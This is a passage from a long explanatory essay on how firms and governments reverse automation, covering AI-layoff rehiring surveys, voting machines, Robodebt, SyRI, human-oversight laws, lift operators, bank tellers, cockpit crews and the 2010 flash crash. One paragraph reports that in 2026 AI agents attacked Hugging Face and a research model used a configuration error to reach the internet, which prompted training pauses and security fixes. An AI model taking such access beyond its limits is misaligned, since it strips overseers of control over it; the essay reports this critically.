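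The two wordings give very different results. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant when bringing* (2025) found that 39% of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI. If that share held among the roughly 2,000 American hiring managers Robert Half surveyed, 780 of them would have seen such cuts. Jobs would then have been restored for about 250 of the 780 (32%) on the narrower wording, or 640 (82%) on the wider one. The narrower wording is easier to believe, and it matches Robert Half's Canadian survey, in which 34% of managers who had eliminated positions had added them back, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

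Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, and its main conclusion is that firms plan their workforce badly. In its survey of 1,163 leaders, 55% of those who had made people redundant because of AI admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 250 leaders, or 21% of the whole sample. But a wrong decision may mean that the firm dismissed the wrong people, and admitting one doesn't mean that the firm rehired anyone. Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) reports a survey of 300 American HR managers, in which 32% of the organisations that had cut jobs to save money through AI had to rehire, a figure that matches Robert Half's 32% only by coincidence.

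SHL, which sells tests for assessing staff, surveyed workers rather than employers and published the results in October 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that 19% of 1,029 American workers and 13% of 1,007 British workers said an employer had laid them off or replaced them with AI and then asked them back.

The American figure is almost certainly too high if "replaced" means losing a job to AI. About 160 million people work in the United States, and 19% of them would be 30 million. By October 2026 employers had announced 121,401 job cuts that they blamed on AI, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in UA.News' *19.1% of respondents in the US said they were asked to return*. Many cuts go unannounced, but not enough to explain a number about 250 times as large. Many respondents must have meant something weaker, such as losing a task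 or a contract.

Payroll records give a much lower figure for returning workers. Visier, a workforce software company, examined data on 2.4 million employees. About 5.3% of laid-off workers later returned to the same employer, a share fairly stable since 2018, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The records cover layoffs for every reason, so they don't measure AI reversals directly. The 5.3% figure is still compatible with a third of firms rehiring. If ten firms each dismiss 100 people and three of them take back 15 each, 30% of the firms have rehired but only 4.5% of the workers have returned.

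A firm can also restore a job without rehiring the person who held it. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports a survey by Careerminds, which sells services to firms that lay people off. Of the organisations that had made AI-led cuts, 35.6% had refilled more than half of the jobs, and another 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. If each organisation had cut the same number of jobs, at least 26% of all the jobs cut would have been refilled.

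Most firms in customer service had little to reverse. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 321 heads of customer service and found that only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. Another 55% had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. Over 80% expected to reduce the number of agents, according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025), but in figures Gartner (2026) published in April, only 31% had made or planned layoffs by early 2027. Many apparently plan to shrink by not replacing people who leave. Surveys of rehiring will miss those cuts because nobody was dismissed.

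### Forecasts that travel as findings

News reports often put predictions next to these survey results. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed job cuts on AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* expects firms to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI. Neither company had counted any such reversals, and their figures aren't comparable, because Gartner's is a share of companies and Forrester's is a share of layoffs. Gartner later forecast that by 2029 firms will need to rehire 30% of the workers they replaced with AI. Both companies sell advice to managers worried about such decisions.

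Gartner also believes that the wider economy influenced most of the recent job cuts. If so, some of the rehiring will happen because business improves, not because AI failed. Among the Canadian managers Robert Half surveyed, 38% named growing demand as a reason for restoring jobs, and the same share named the unexpected need for supervision.

### Why the work came back

In Robert Half's American survey, managers whose firms had restored jobs most often cited know-how or context that AI couldn't replace (40%). They also cited more supervision than they had expected (38%) and disappointing productivity (35%). Managers could name several reasons.

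Firms planning job cuts can easily overlook the time needed to supervise AI. Canadian workers told Robert Half that checking and refining take up 33% of their time on a task when they use generative AI. Suppose a team of twelve does a task that takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes 45 minutes, including 15 minutes of checking. A manager who forgets the checking expects the task to take 30 minutes and cuts the team to six, but the work needs nine people. The firm rehires three and reports in a survey that it has reversed its cuts, although AI still does much of the work and the team is three people smaller than it was originally.

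Customer complaints are another reason firms give work back to people. The Washington Times (2026) reports that frustrated customers led online retailers and financial technology companies to quietly rehire some of the writers, programmers and service staff they had replaced. A better bot could resolve complaints about wrong answers, but not complaints about having to talk to a bot at all. To tell the two apart, a firm could compare how often customers complain after a bot solves their problem and after a person does. If the rates are the same, customers didn't much mind the bot.

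Of the five companies discussed here, only Klarna plausibly went back partly because customers wanted a person:

| Company | What people do | Main reason | Would a better system remove the reason? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 customer service jobs | Misjudged workload and union pressure | Yes, if it took over enough of the calls |
| Klarna | Complicated and sensitive enquiries | Poor answers | Mostly, unless customers want a person |
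| Ford | Design reviews, teaching, correcting AI tools | Missing know-how | Perhaps, if the tools acquire the know-how |
| Tesla | Parts of car assembly | Unreliable machines | Yes, and new designs removed some of the work |
| IBM | New kinds of entry-level job | Fear of running out of experts | Only if IBM stops needing experts |

Human contact appears to play a larger role in the surveys. Among managers who had restored jobs, 37% in Canada and 39% in the United States gave relationships with people as a reason. These figures are probably upper limits on the role of human contact, because looking after a client relationship also involves tasks that software does well, such as remembering what the client bought last year. In most of the cases, firms gave work back to people because the machines weren't good enough, and this reason weakens as the machines improve.

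### Returning on other terms

Work that returns to people may not go to those who lost it, and Forrester expects the restored jobs to go offshore or pay less. This is still a forecast, and none of the surveys measures how many jobs returned offshore or at lower pay. ITPro reports that Forrester also thinks firms often use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

Of the workers in SHL's survey whose former employers had asked them back, 51% would want a substantial pay rise and 42% would want guarantees about their future, though few would refuse outright. An employer that finds these terms too expensive can hire cheaper workers abroad, but if it lacks know-how, those workers won't have it either. Ford paid for experienced workers because it needed their know-how.

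New job titles may also come with less authority. According to The Washington Times, IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta have added workers in redefined roles to help guide their AI services. These workers might be able to stop the software, as the engineers who review Ford's designs can, or they might only clean up its output.

### While the experts can still be found

Most of these reversals came early. Commonwealth Bank reversed course in less than two months, and 52.1% of the HR leaders in the Careerminds survey had rehired for eliminated jobs within six months. In terms of the loan desk, these firms believed the software was worth 1.2, learned it was worth 0.8, and could still hire people worth 1.0. They corrected their mistake before people lost enough skill to lower the return threshold. A ratchet would become visible later, if software that had been better than people for ten years stopped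 being better.

Even firms that gave work back to people early had losses. A third of the HR professionals in the Careerminds survey said their companies had lost critical skills through the layoffs, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds*, and 28.1% said the remaining staff couldn't fill the gap. The surveys may also miss the firms in the worst position, because a company that wants its experts back but can't find any doesn't show up as having rehired.

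Ford took longer than the others, but it could draw on engineers who had learned their trade over decades at Ford or its suppliers, when people still did the work that Ford later tried to automate. A carmaker that finds a similar fault in 2045 will need engineers who are beginners now, and it will find them only if somebody hires and trains them while software still seems to make that unnecessary.

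## Laws, courts and agreements that keep or restore human decisions

Ford and Klarna could hire people again as soon as their managers wanted to. A firm under heavier competition may not have that freedom. In the two-bank game, for example, a bank loses profit if it alone goes back to human review. A public rule can remove this obstacle because it binds all competitors at once. Regulators require every airline to fly large passenger jets with two pilots, so no airline can undercut the others by using one. If a law required every bank to have an officer review each refusal, no bank would lose customers to competitors that skipped the review.

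The rule works only as far as the state can enforce it. A foreign lender might reach the same customers through an app, and a local bank might secretly skip the reviews. If skipping them saves the bank 2 a year and inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to be more than 8 for the bank to lose money on average by skipping them.

Public agencies have no competitors, so the people they deal with can't go elsewhere. Someone who gets a false demand from the welfare office can't put pressure on it by leaving, as a bad firm's customers can, and needs a court or an election instead. Many of the best-documented reversals therefore come from government.

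### Back to paper ballots

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, roughly two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Each machine stored the votes on an electronic module, counted them and printed the totals. Supporters expected faster results, lower costs and fewer spoiled ballots, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). The political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, a physicist, challenged the machines, as EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009) reports. They objected partly because the public could not check the software. The interior ministry had refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

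Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and "without special expert knowledge". In its summary of the reasons, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), the court rejected the argument that official tests of the machines could make up for the lack of such checks. It also saw no need for the machines' extra speed, because hand counts already gave a provisional result within a few hours. The court let the election stand because nobody had shown that a machine had malfunctioned. Parliament may still allow voting machines that also record each vote in some other way that people can check, but Germany has not used voting machines in a federal election since 2005.

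Germany could return to paper easily because only about two million of its roughly 48 million voters in 2005 had used machines. The Netherlands had more to reverse, since 90% of its voters used a Nedap machine, as the security researchers Rop Gonggrijp and Willem-Jan Hengeveld reported in 2007. They showed that someone with brief access to a machine before an election could take control of its results, and that its radio signals could reveal a person's vote several metres away. In 2008 the Dutch government withdrew its approval of the paperless machines and rejected a proposal for a new generation, according to The Brad Blog's *German High Court* (2009). Dutch voters went back to marking paper with a pencil.

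A country that had automated nearly all of its voting could return to counting ballots by hand because the work takes little skill. Volunteers can learn it in an evening, so years without practice mattered little. The number of voters also limits the number of ballots, so making counting cheaper doesn't create more of it, unlike at the imaginary bank, where quick answers attracted ten times as many applications.

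After badly punched cards delayed Florida's result in the 2000 U.S. presidential election, Congress responded by giving states money for new voting equipment, and some Florida counties bought touchscreens that kept no paper record. In 2006, Sarasota County's touchscreens recorded no vote on about 18,000 ballots in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Officials had no paper ballots to recount, so they couldn't tell whether voters had skipped the race or the machines had lost their votes. The next year, Florida's legislature required paper ballots for most voters.

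Other states made similar changes. The Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group, estimates that the share of American votes with a paper record rose from about 82% in 2016 to 98% in 2024. People regained the ability to check the machine's count and replace it with their own. Scanners still count most of these ballots, so people took back much less of the work than in Germany or the Netherlands.

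### Robodebt and SyRI

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used tax records to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The tax office recorded income by the year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the program divided the year's income evenly across all 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. Her annual income would be $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The program would count $1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and would bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

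Before Robodebt, officers looked for evidence, such as payslips from employers, and only then demanded money. The scheme made recipients disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would be unlawful without new legislation. The government did not stop raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, when it faced a case brought by legal aid lawyers. It then conceded in the Federal Court that their client's debt was invalid. In 2021 the court said the government had wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

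Commonwealth Bank took less than two months to restore the jobs it had cut, but the Australian government took about four years to abandon Robodebt. The government lost no customers in that time, and many recipients paid because they couldn't prove that the program was wrong. Eventually, officials again had to have evidence before claiming a debt. They could still use computers to compare benefit records with tax records when choosing whom to ask.

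The Dutch system SyRI (short for "system risk indication") combined government records, such as those on work, housing, taxes and benefits, to flag people whom officials might investigate for fraud. Officials made the final decision from the start. Civil rights groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people it flagged could check how it worked.

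The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended. But in 2024 the Dutch senate approved a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, that allows agencies to pool data in certain partnerships.

### What made these reversals possible

Governments have cancelled many less famous systems. The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University studied them for Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2022). Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) says the study covered 61 projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. Whittaker and Taylor, two lawyers who summarised the study, mention systems that missed their goals or did serious harm, and others that met opposition from local communities, journalists or people who went to court. A count of cancellations can't show how often governments reverse automation, because it leaves out the systems they kept.

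A system that misses its goals may return in a better version, as happened with Tesla's machines. Some of the courts' reasons still apply however much a system improves. For example, a voting computer that never makes a mistake fails the German test if voters can't check it.

| Case | What critics could point to | Who pressed for change | What people could use instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida touchscreens, 2007 | 18,000 ballots with no vote in a close race | Voters and legislators | Paper ballots |
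| Dutch voting computers, 2008 | A demonstration of tampering | Campaigners | Hand counts |
| German voting computers, 2009 | Votes that nobody could check | Two voters, in court | Hand counts |
| Robodebt, 2019 | False debts | Recipients and their lawyers | Officers asking for evidence |
| SyRI, 2020 | A secret risk model | Civil rights groups and a union, in court | Ordinary fraud investigations |

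Visible harm helped bring about the reversals in Florida and Australia, but the German case succeeded without proof that any vote had been lost. In all five cases, somebody outside the agency could force a decision through a lawsuit or an election, and people had a working method to go back to.

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and hundreds of people who ran branches were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting. Branch managers sued and won in 2019, and Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024. People had regained the power to reject what the software showed, but the Post Office was still running it in 2025 because it had no replacement ready.

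### Rules that reserve a decision for a person

Courts usually act after a system has caused harm, but lawmakers can also reserve a role for people in advance. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If a bank relies on the contract or consent exception, an applicant can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in.

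The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could hire an officer to sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case where a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person signs off at the end. Each case therefore depends on how heavily the lender relied on the score, which is hard for an applicant to prove.

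Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI, including programs that assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard a result and stop the system. Another article requires a bank that uses such a program to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices.

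On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes another law signed the same day, which stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

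Under the dismissal rule in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies mainly on a program's output will need a person to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the program and whom to contact. Once someone has shown that the employer used such a program, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely mainly on the program.

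So the reviewer has real authority on paper, since the employer can't use the output if she says no. But the corroboration requirement is weak. An earlier version of the bill required her to conduct an independent investigation, while the final version lets her use the same data as the program. If a faulty badge reader records a worker as absent for a week and the program recommends dismissal, the badge records will appear to support that recommendation when she checks them.

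Enforcement is also weaker than in the earlier versions. One of them would have let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the labour commissioner and public prosecutors, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). California's workers will therefore have to persuade an official to act for them, unlike the people outside the government who went to court themselves in the German, Dutch and Australian cases.

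The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, skipping it saves $20. An employer who considered only the fine would therefore skip the review if the chance of being fined was below 4%. The real risk is larger because a violation can also lead to orders such as reinstating the worker, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains. Employers were concerned enough about the cost of the rules that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed them.

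### The right to reach a person

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), covers large companies and providers of basic services such as water and energy. They may use AI, but they must let customers reach a trained person on request. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), companies may not offer only an answering machine, and at least 95% of callers who ask for a person must get one within three minutes. Dissatisfied callers can ask for a supervisor. Cuatrecasas' *Impact of the new Customer Service Act* (2025) gives 28 December 2026 as the deadline for companies to adapt.

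This duty is easy to check. At least 95% of callers who ask for a person must reach one within three minutes, and companies must have an outside auditor examine their service figures every year. But a company could meet the three-minute rule with clerks who can't change anything. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit addresses that problem for borrowers. If a lender used automated processing to assess an applicant, the applicant can ask for an explanation, give her own view and have the lender review the decision.

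Spain's rule could still make automation easier to reverse. Every large company will have to keep some trained staff who talk to customers every day, even if its chatbot improves. If a company later wants people to answer more of its calls, those staff could teach the others.

### Can the law require oversight that works?

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind protect people. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, and agencies and suppliers can avoid responsibility for harm by pointing to the person in charge. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises similar doubts about recent American policy, which treats human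 review as the default safeguard for AI in government.

Suppose a welfare office wants a program to decide who loses benefits, and the program would wrongly cut off 1,000 people a year. The public might reject the plan. The office then adds a reviewer, who has little time and catches 50 of the errors, and the plan gets approval because a person now checks every case. Those 50 people are better off than they would be if the program ran without review. But if the office would otherwise have dropped the plan, adding the reviewer helped cause the other 950 errors.

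This objection is strongest where an agency adopts a controversial system only because human review is promised. If the agency would use the program even without the oversight rule, the objection is much less serious, because weak review still does some good.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review both through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. This suggests that a law could answer his own objection by requiring oversight that passes a test, instead of only requiring that a person be involved.

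A regulator could use planted errors for this, as at the loan desk. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, her catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The law could set a minimum rate and require the agency to suspend the program, or give reviewers fewer cases, when their catch rate falls below it. Neither California's law nor Article 14 sets such a minimum.

Reviewers might be more careful if they knew when the test was coming, and the test can't settle whether a government should use the program at all. Even if a reviewer caught every false match that SyRI produced, the people it flagged would still be unable to see why.

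### A contract on the docks

Workers can also win limits on automation by bargaining. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, shut down ports on the American East and Gulf coasts for three days. In February 2025 its members approved a new contract that runs until September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment but lets employers introduce other new technology under conditions that protect jobs.

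This contract binds competing employers as a law would, because the union negotiates with an association of employers from Maine to Texas. None of them can gain an advantage over the others by building a fully automated terminal. Ports outside the agreement still can, and Los Angeles and Long Beach, where another union represents the dockworkers, already have automated terminals.

The contract protects jobs more than it protects human decision-making. It has defined "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal might let software plan every move as long as people still take part in the work. But keeping those jobs gives the union some power in later negotiations. Employers had to negotiate in 2024 because they couldn't unload ships without dockworkers. If employers still need dockworkers in 2030, the union can strike again, but a strike would have little effect on a terminal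 that ran without people.

### Pauses by AI developers

AI developers paused some of their own work in 2026, although no law required them to. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company tightened its security, blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents look for ways out. After fixing the flaws they found, it resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits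 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems but had not verified the repairs. The pauses are evidence that a company can stop even in a highly competitive industry. But most were short, and the companies themselves decided when to start again. Eleven days is also too short to show whether OpenAI's staff could do without its best models permanently.

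## What earlier shifts to machines show about who stayed in control

OpenAI's staff went without their best models for 11 days, but older cases of automation have lasted long enough to show what people lost and kept. Most American office buildings have had no lift operators for half a century, and banks, airlines and stock exchanges also gave work to machines decades ago. In each case we can ask whether the machine stayed, whether the jobs stayed, whether people could do the work again, and who makes the final decisions.

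### Why lifts kept their operators for fifty years

A lift operator rode in the lift, worked the doors and stopped the car level with each floor by hand. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the driverless lift to 1900 and reports that people hated it. They walked in, saw nobody at the controls and walked out. In his account, the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with driverless lifts, and building owners demanded a change only after New York's operators went on strike in 1945.

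Early automatic lifts served busy buildings badly, so distrust explains less of the delay than this suggests. The historian Lee Gray explains in *The History of Operatorless Elevators* that they answered one call at a time, and everyone else had to wait until that trip ended. They stopped level with the floor only at low speeds, and passengers had to open and close the doors themselves. Suppose 300 people arrive at an office tower in the morning. If a push-button car takes one rider per trip and each trip lasts a minute, it needs five hours to take everyone up. An operator who takes 12 people on each three-minute trip needs 75 minutes.

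Engineers removed these faults one by one. In the early 1920s they found a way to stop fast lifts level with the floor, and in 1925 engineers at the manufacturer Otis applied for patents on a lift that picked up everyone going the same way. One design needed no operator, while another kept one to press the buttons and work the doors. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* interprets the second design's many extra switches as a sign of reluctance to remove the operator. As a compromise, some buildings used operators during rush hours and push buttons the rest of the day.

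Once a machine could handle the crowds, owners could save on wages by dropping the lift operators. Gray quotes a 1927 estimate that two lifts running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Nichols, in *The Evolution of Elevators*, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. He presumably means the first in a large building, since small apartment houses had used lifts without operators for decades. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that its electronic system made push-button lifts practical in busy offices for the first time, and that it cost only 2.5% more to install than operator-run lifts.

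Trust mattered most once the machines were good enough to replace operators. In 1954 the manufacturer Westinghouse introduced a lift in New York that asked passengers to press a button and told them what to do if the car stopped. The New Yorker, quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, explained that many new buildings had automatic lifts but would keep operators in them until the owners thought the tenants brave enough to press the buttons. So distrust kept people working beside a machine that could replace them, but probably for years rather than half a century.

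The strike's effect is harder to judge. In September 1945, about 15,000 lift operators and other building workers walked out in Manhattan, according to Time. Around 1.5 million people stayed away from work over six days, according to *Our History*, by the union SEIU 32BJ. The Evening Post's *Lift Strike Ends* (1945) reported that the strike ended after New York's governor called for arbitration. Henn puts the city's lost taxes at $100 million. The strike gave building owners a new reason to want push-button lifts.

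But operators did not disappear soon afterwards. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 25,000 of them in 1910, 68,000 in 1930 and 95,000 in 1950. Their number grew because cities kept putting up tall buildings, even though driverless lifts already existed in 1910. It then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. In New York, it fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 by 1963, according to a union president quoted by Realtime1960s. The timing of the decline fits the arrival of a driverless lift that worked in busy offices at least as well as it fits the strike.

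Operators could halt a city by striking because office lifts did not run without them. They lost this power as owners installed automatic lifts. They had also had some authority over who went upstairs. In a 1953 newspaper clipping in the Pessimists Archive, a union leader argued that operators prevented robberies and pointed out that they carried badges and had certain police powers. By 1963, some young women in New York refused to board an empty lift and waited until half a dozen people were inside.

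When elevators lost their operators, passengers took over choosing the floor and got a red stop button, but nobody in the car took over the operator's job of guarding. Bringing operators back would be easy, since a beginner can learn to press the buttons in a morning, and a few buildings still pay for them.

### Two halves of the bank teller story

Chemical Bank installed an early networked cash machine in New York in 1969, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. *Toil and Technology*, by the economist James Bessen (2015), found that such machines had not replaced bank tellers, although many people had expected them to. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000 (Econlife, 2015).

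The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes Bessen's explanation that cash machines made branches cheaper. The number of tellers needed at an average city branch fell from about 21 to about 13, so banks opened more branches. Looser regulation also encouraged them to expand. A bank with 100 branches would have needed to grow to about 162 to employ as many tellers as before, and growth on roughly that scale offset the loss.

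However, tellers' share of all jobs fell by about a sixth between 1985 and 2002, because total American employment grew faster, by about 27%. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* finds that the number of tellers has also fallen, by nearly 30% since 2010, to a little over 340,000, and that job advertisements have fallen by almost two-thirds. It lists digital banking and mobile apps among the causes.

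In March 2026 the writer David Oks published the essay *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. The cash machine took over one of a teller's tasks, but customers still had reasons to visit the branch. Phone apps removed many of those reasons, and making a branch cheaper to run doesn't help a bank if its customers no longer visit. Oks warns against taking comfort from past technologies, and in a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily he calls the usual account "only the first half of the story". That first half remains popular. For example, in August 2026 Fortune (2026) compared AI with the cash machine and ended its count of tellers in 2010.

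Comforting statistics about whole occupations have a similar weakness. Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, the lift operator, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). But an occupation that lost nine-tenths of its workers would still count as surviving. The census also dropped telegraph operators, but Bessen attributes that to obsolete technology rather than automation, so his count leaves out some jobs lost to technological change.

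Bessen's point about demand is still sound. The World Economic Forum (2016) reports that machines came to do 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weaving jobs grew. Each yard took a fiftieth of the work, so jobs could grow only if people bought more than 50 times as much cloth, which they did because it had become so cheap. Weaving jobs in America declined in the 20th century, when people already had about as much cloth as they wanted. How long the jobs last therefore depends on how much more people will buy, and a job count taken too early can miss the decline.

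Cash machines took over little decision-making. Tellers never had much say in whether customers could withdraw their own money, and managers still set the limits that the machines apply. The tellers who remained spent more time selling accounts and loans, and little of their new work involved supervising the machines. Banks could put more people behind counters again, but they would first have to reopen the branches they closed.

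### From five in the cockpit to two

On long flights in the late 1940s, an airliner's cockpit could hold five people: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios let the pilots talk to the ground themselves. Navigation equipment that tracked the aircraft's position replaced the navigator during the 1960s and 1970s. The flight engineer, who watched the engines and fuel, lasted longest. Pilots' unions in the United States argued that the new jets still needed a third person, and President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. In 1981 it concluded that two pilots could fly the jets safely, and airlines soon began flying the Boeing 767 with two.

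The number of pilots at the controls has stayed at two for over forty years, although autopilots have improved enormously. Manufacturers and some airlines proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other slept, so that two pilots could make a long flight that now needs three or four. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of the idea and published its conclusions in 2025. The researchers found that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots on duty. They worried that a lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, that a woken colleague would need time to become alert, and that no second person would be there to catch mistakes.

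This finding applies to today's cockpits, and the agency may decide differently about better ones. But the agency required supporters of automation to prove their case first. The loan desk had no such rule, so the bank could remove its loan officers as soon as the software looked cheaper.

The law gives the captain final authority over an aircraft, but whether the captain can exercise it depends on the aircraft's design. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew did not know what was pushing the nose down. The second crew knew of the danger and cut power to the motor MCAS used, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by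 hand.

The pilots had the authority to overrule the program but not the means. Regulators regained control over the design, but only after the second crash, when they grounded the aircraft around the world. The United States kept it grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the program to compare two sensors and limited its force so that a pilot could counter it by pulling back.

People have sometimes deliberately let a machine overrule a person. In July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in Germany when an air traffic controller told one crew to descend and their automatic warning system told them to climb. They obeyed the controller. The other crew also descended, as their own warning system had instructed, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the warning system even if a controller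 disagrees, because a person is too slow to coordinate two aircraft in the last seconds. People at the international aviation body can change that rule, but the controller on duty can't.

### When the trading floor went quiet

Brokers at the New York Stock Exchange once met on a trading floor and agreed prices with specialists, who each ran the market in certain stocks. The exchange moved most of this trading to computers in 2006 and 2007, later than many others, when its customers were already leaving. According to a 2010 U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission paper on the structure of the stock market, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009. The average time to carry out a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7.

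The flash crash of 6 May 2010 tested who controlled the new market. That afternoon, with prices already falling, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the share prices of 500 large American companies. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

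Within minutes the main American share index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and some shares sold for a cent. Then the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon recovered. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels.

So a machine stopped the fall under a rule that people had written beforehand, and people decided afterwards which trades would stand. The two American regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash, and the futures exchange disputed the blame it put on the selling program. In 2015 American prosecutors accused a trader working from his parents' house near London of helping to cause the crash with orders he never meant to fill. The exchanges had acted without waiting for agreement about the cause. From June 2010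 they paused trading in any of the 500 companies' shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes, and they later extended such limits to almost all shares.

Rules of this kind, called circuit breakers, also stop the whole market. On four days in March 2020, share prices fell by 7% and all trading stopped for 15 minutes. A trader can do little in the 0.7 seconds that an order takes, but in 15 minutes she can call her clients and switch off a program. The rule gives her the time that the loan officer with 72 seconds per file lacks. It doesn't help if the harm stays below the threshold, because the machines keep trading.

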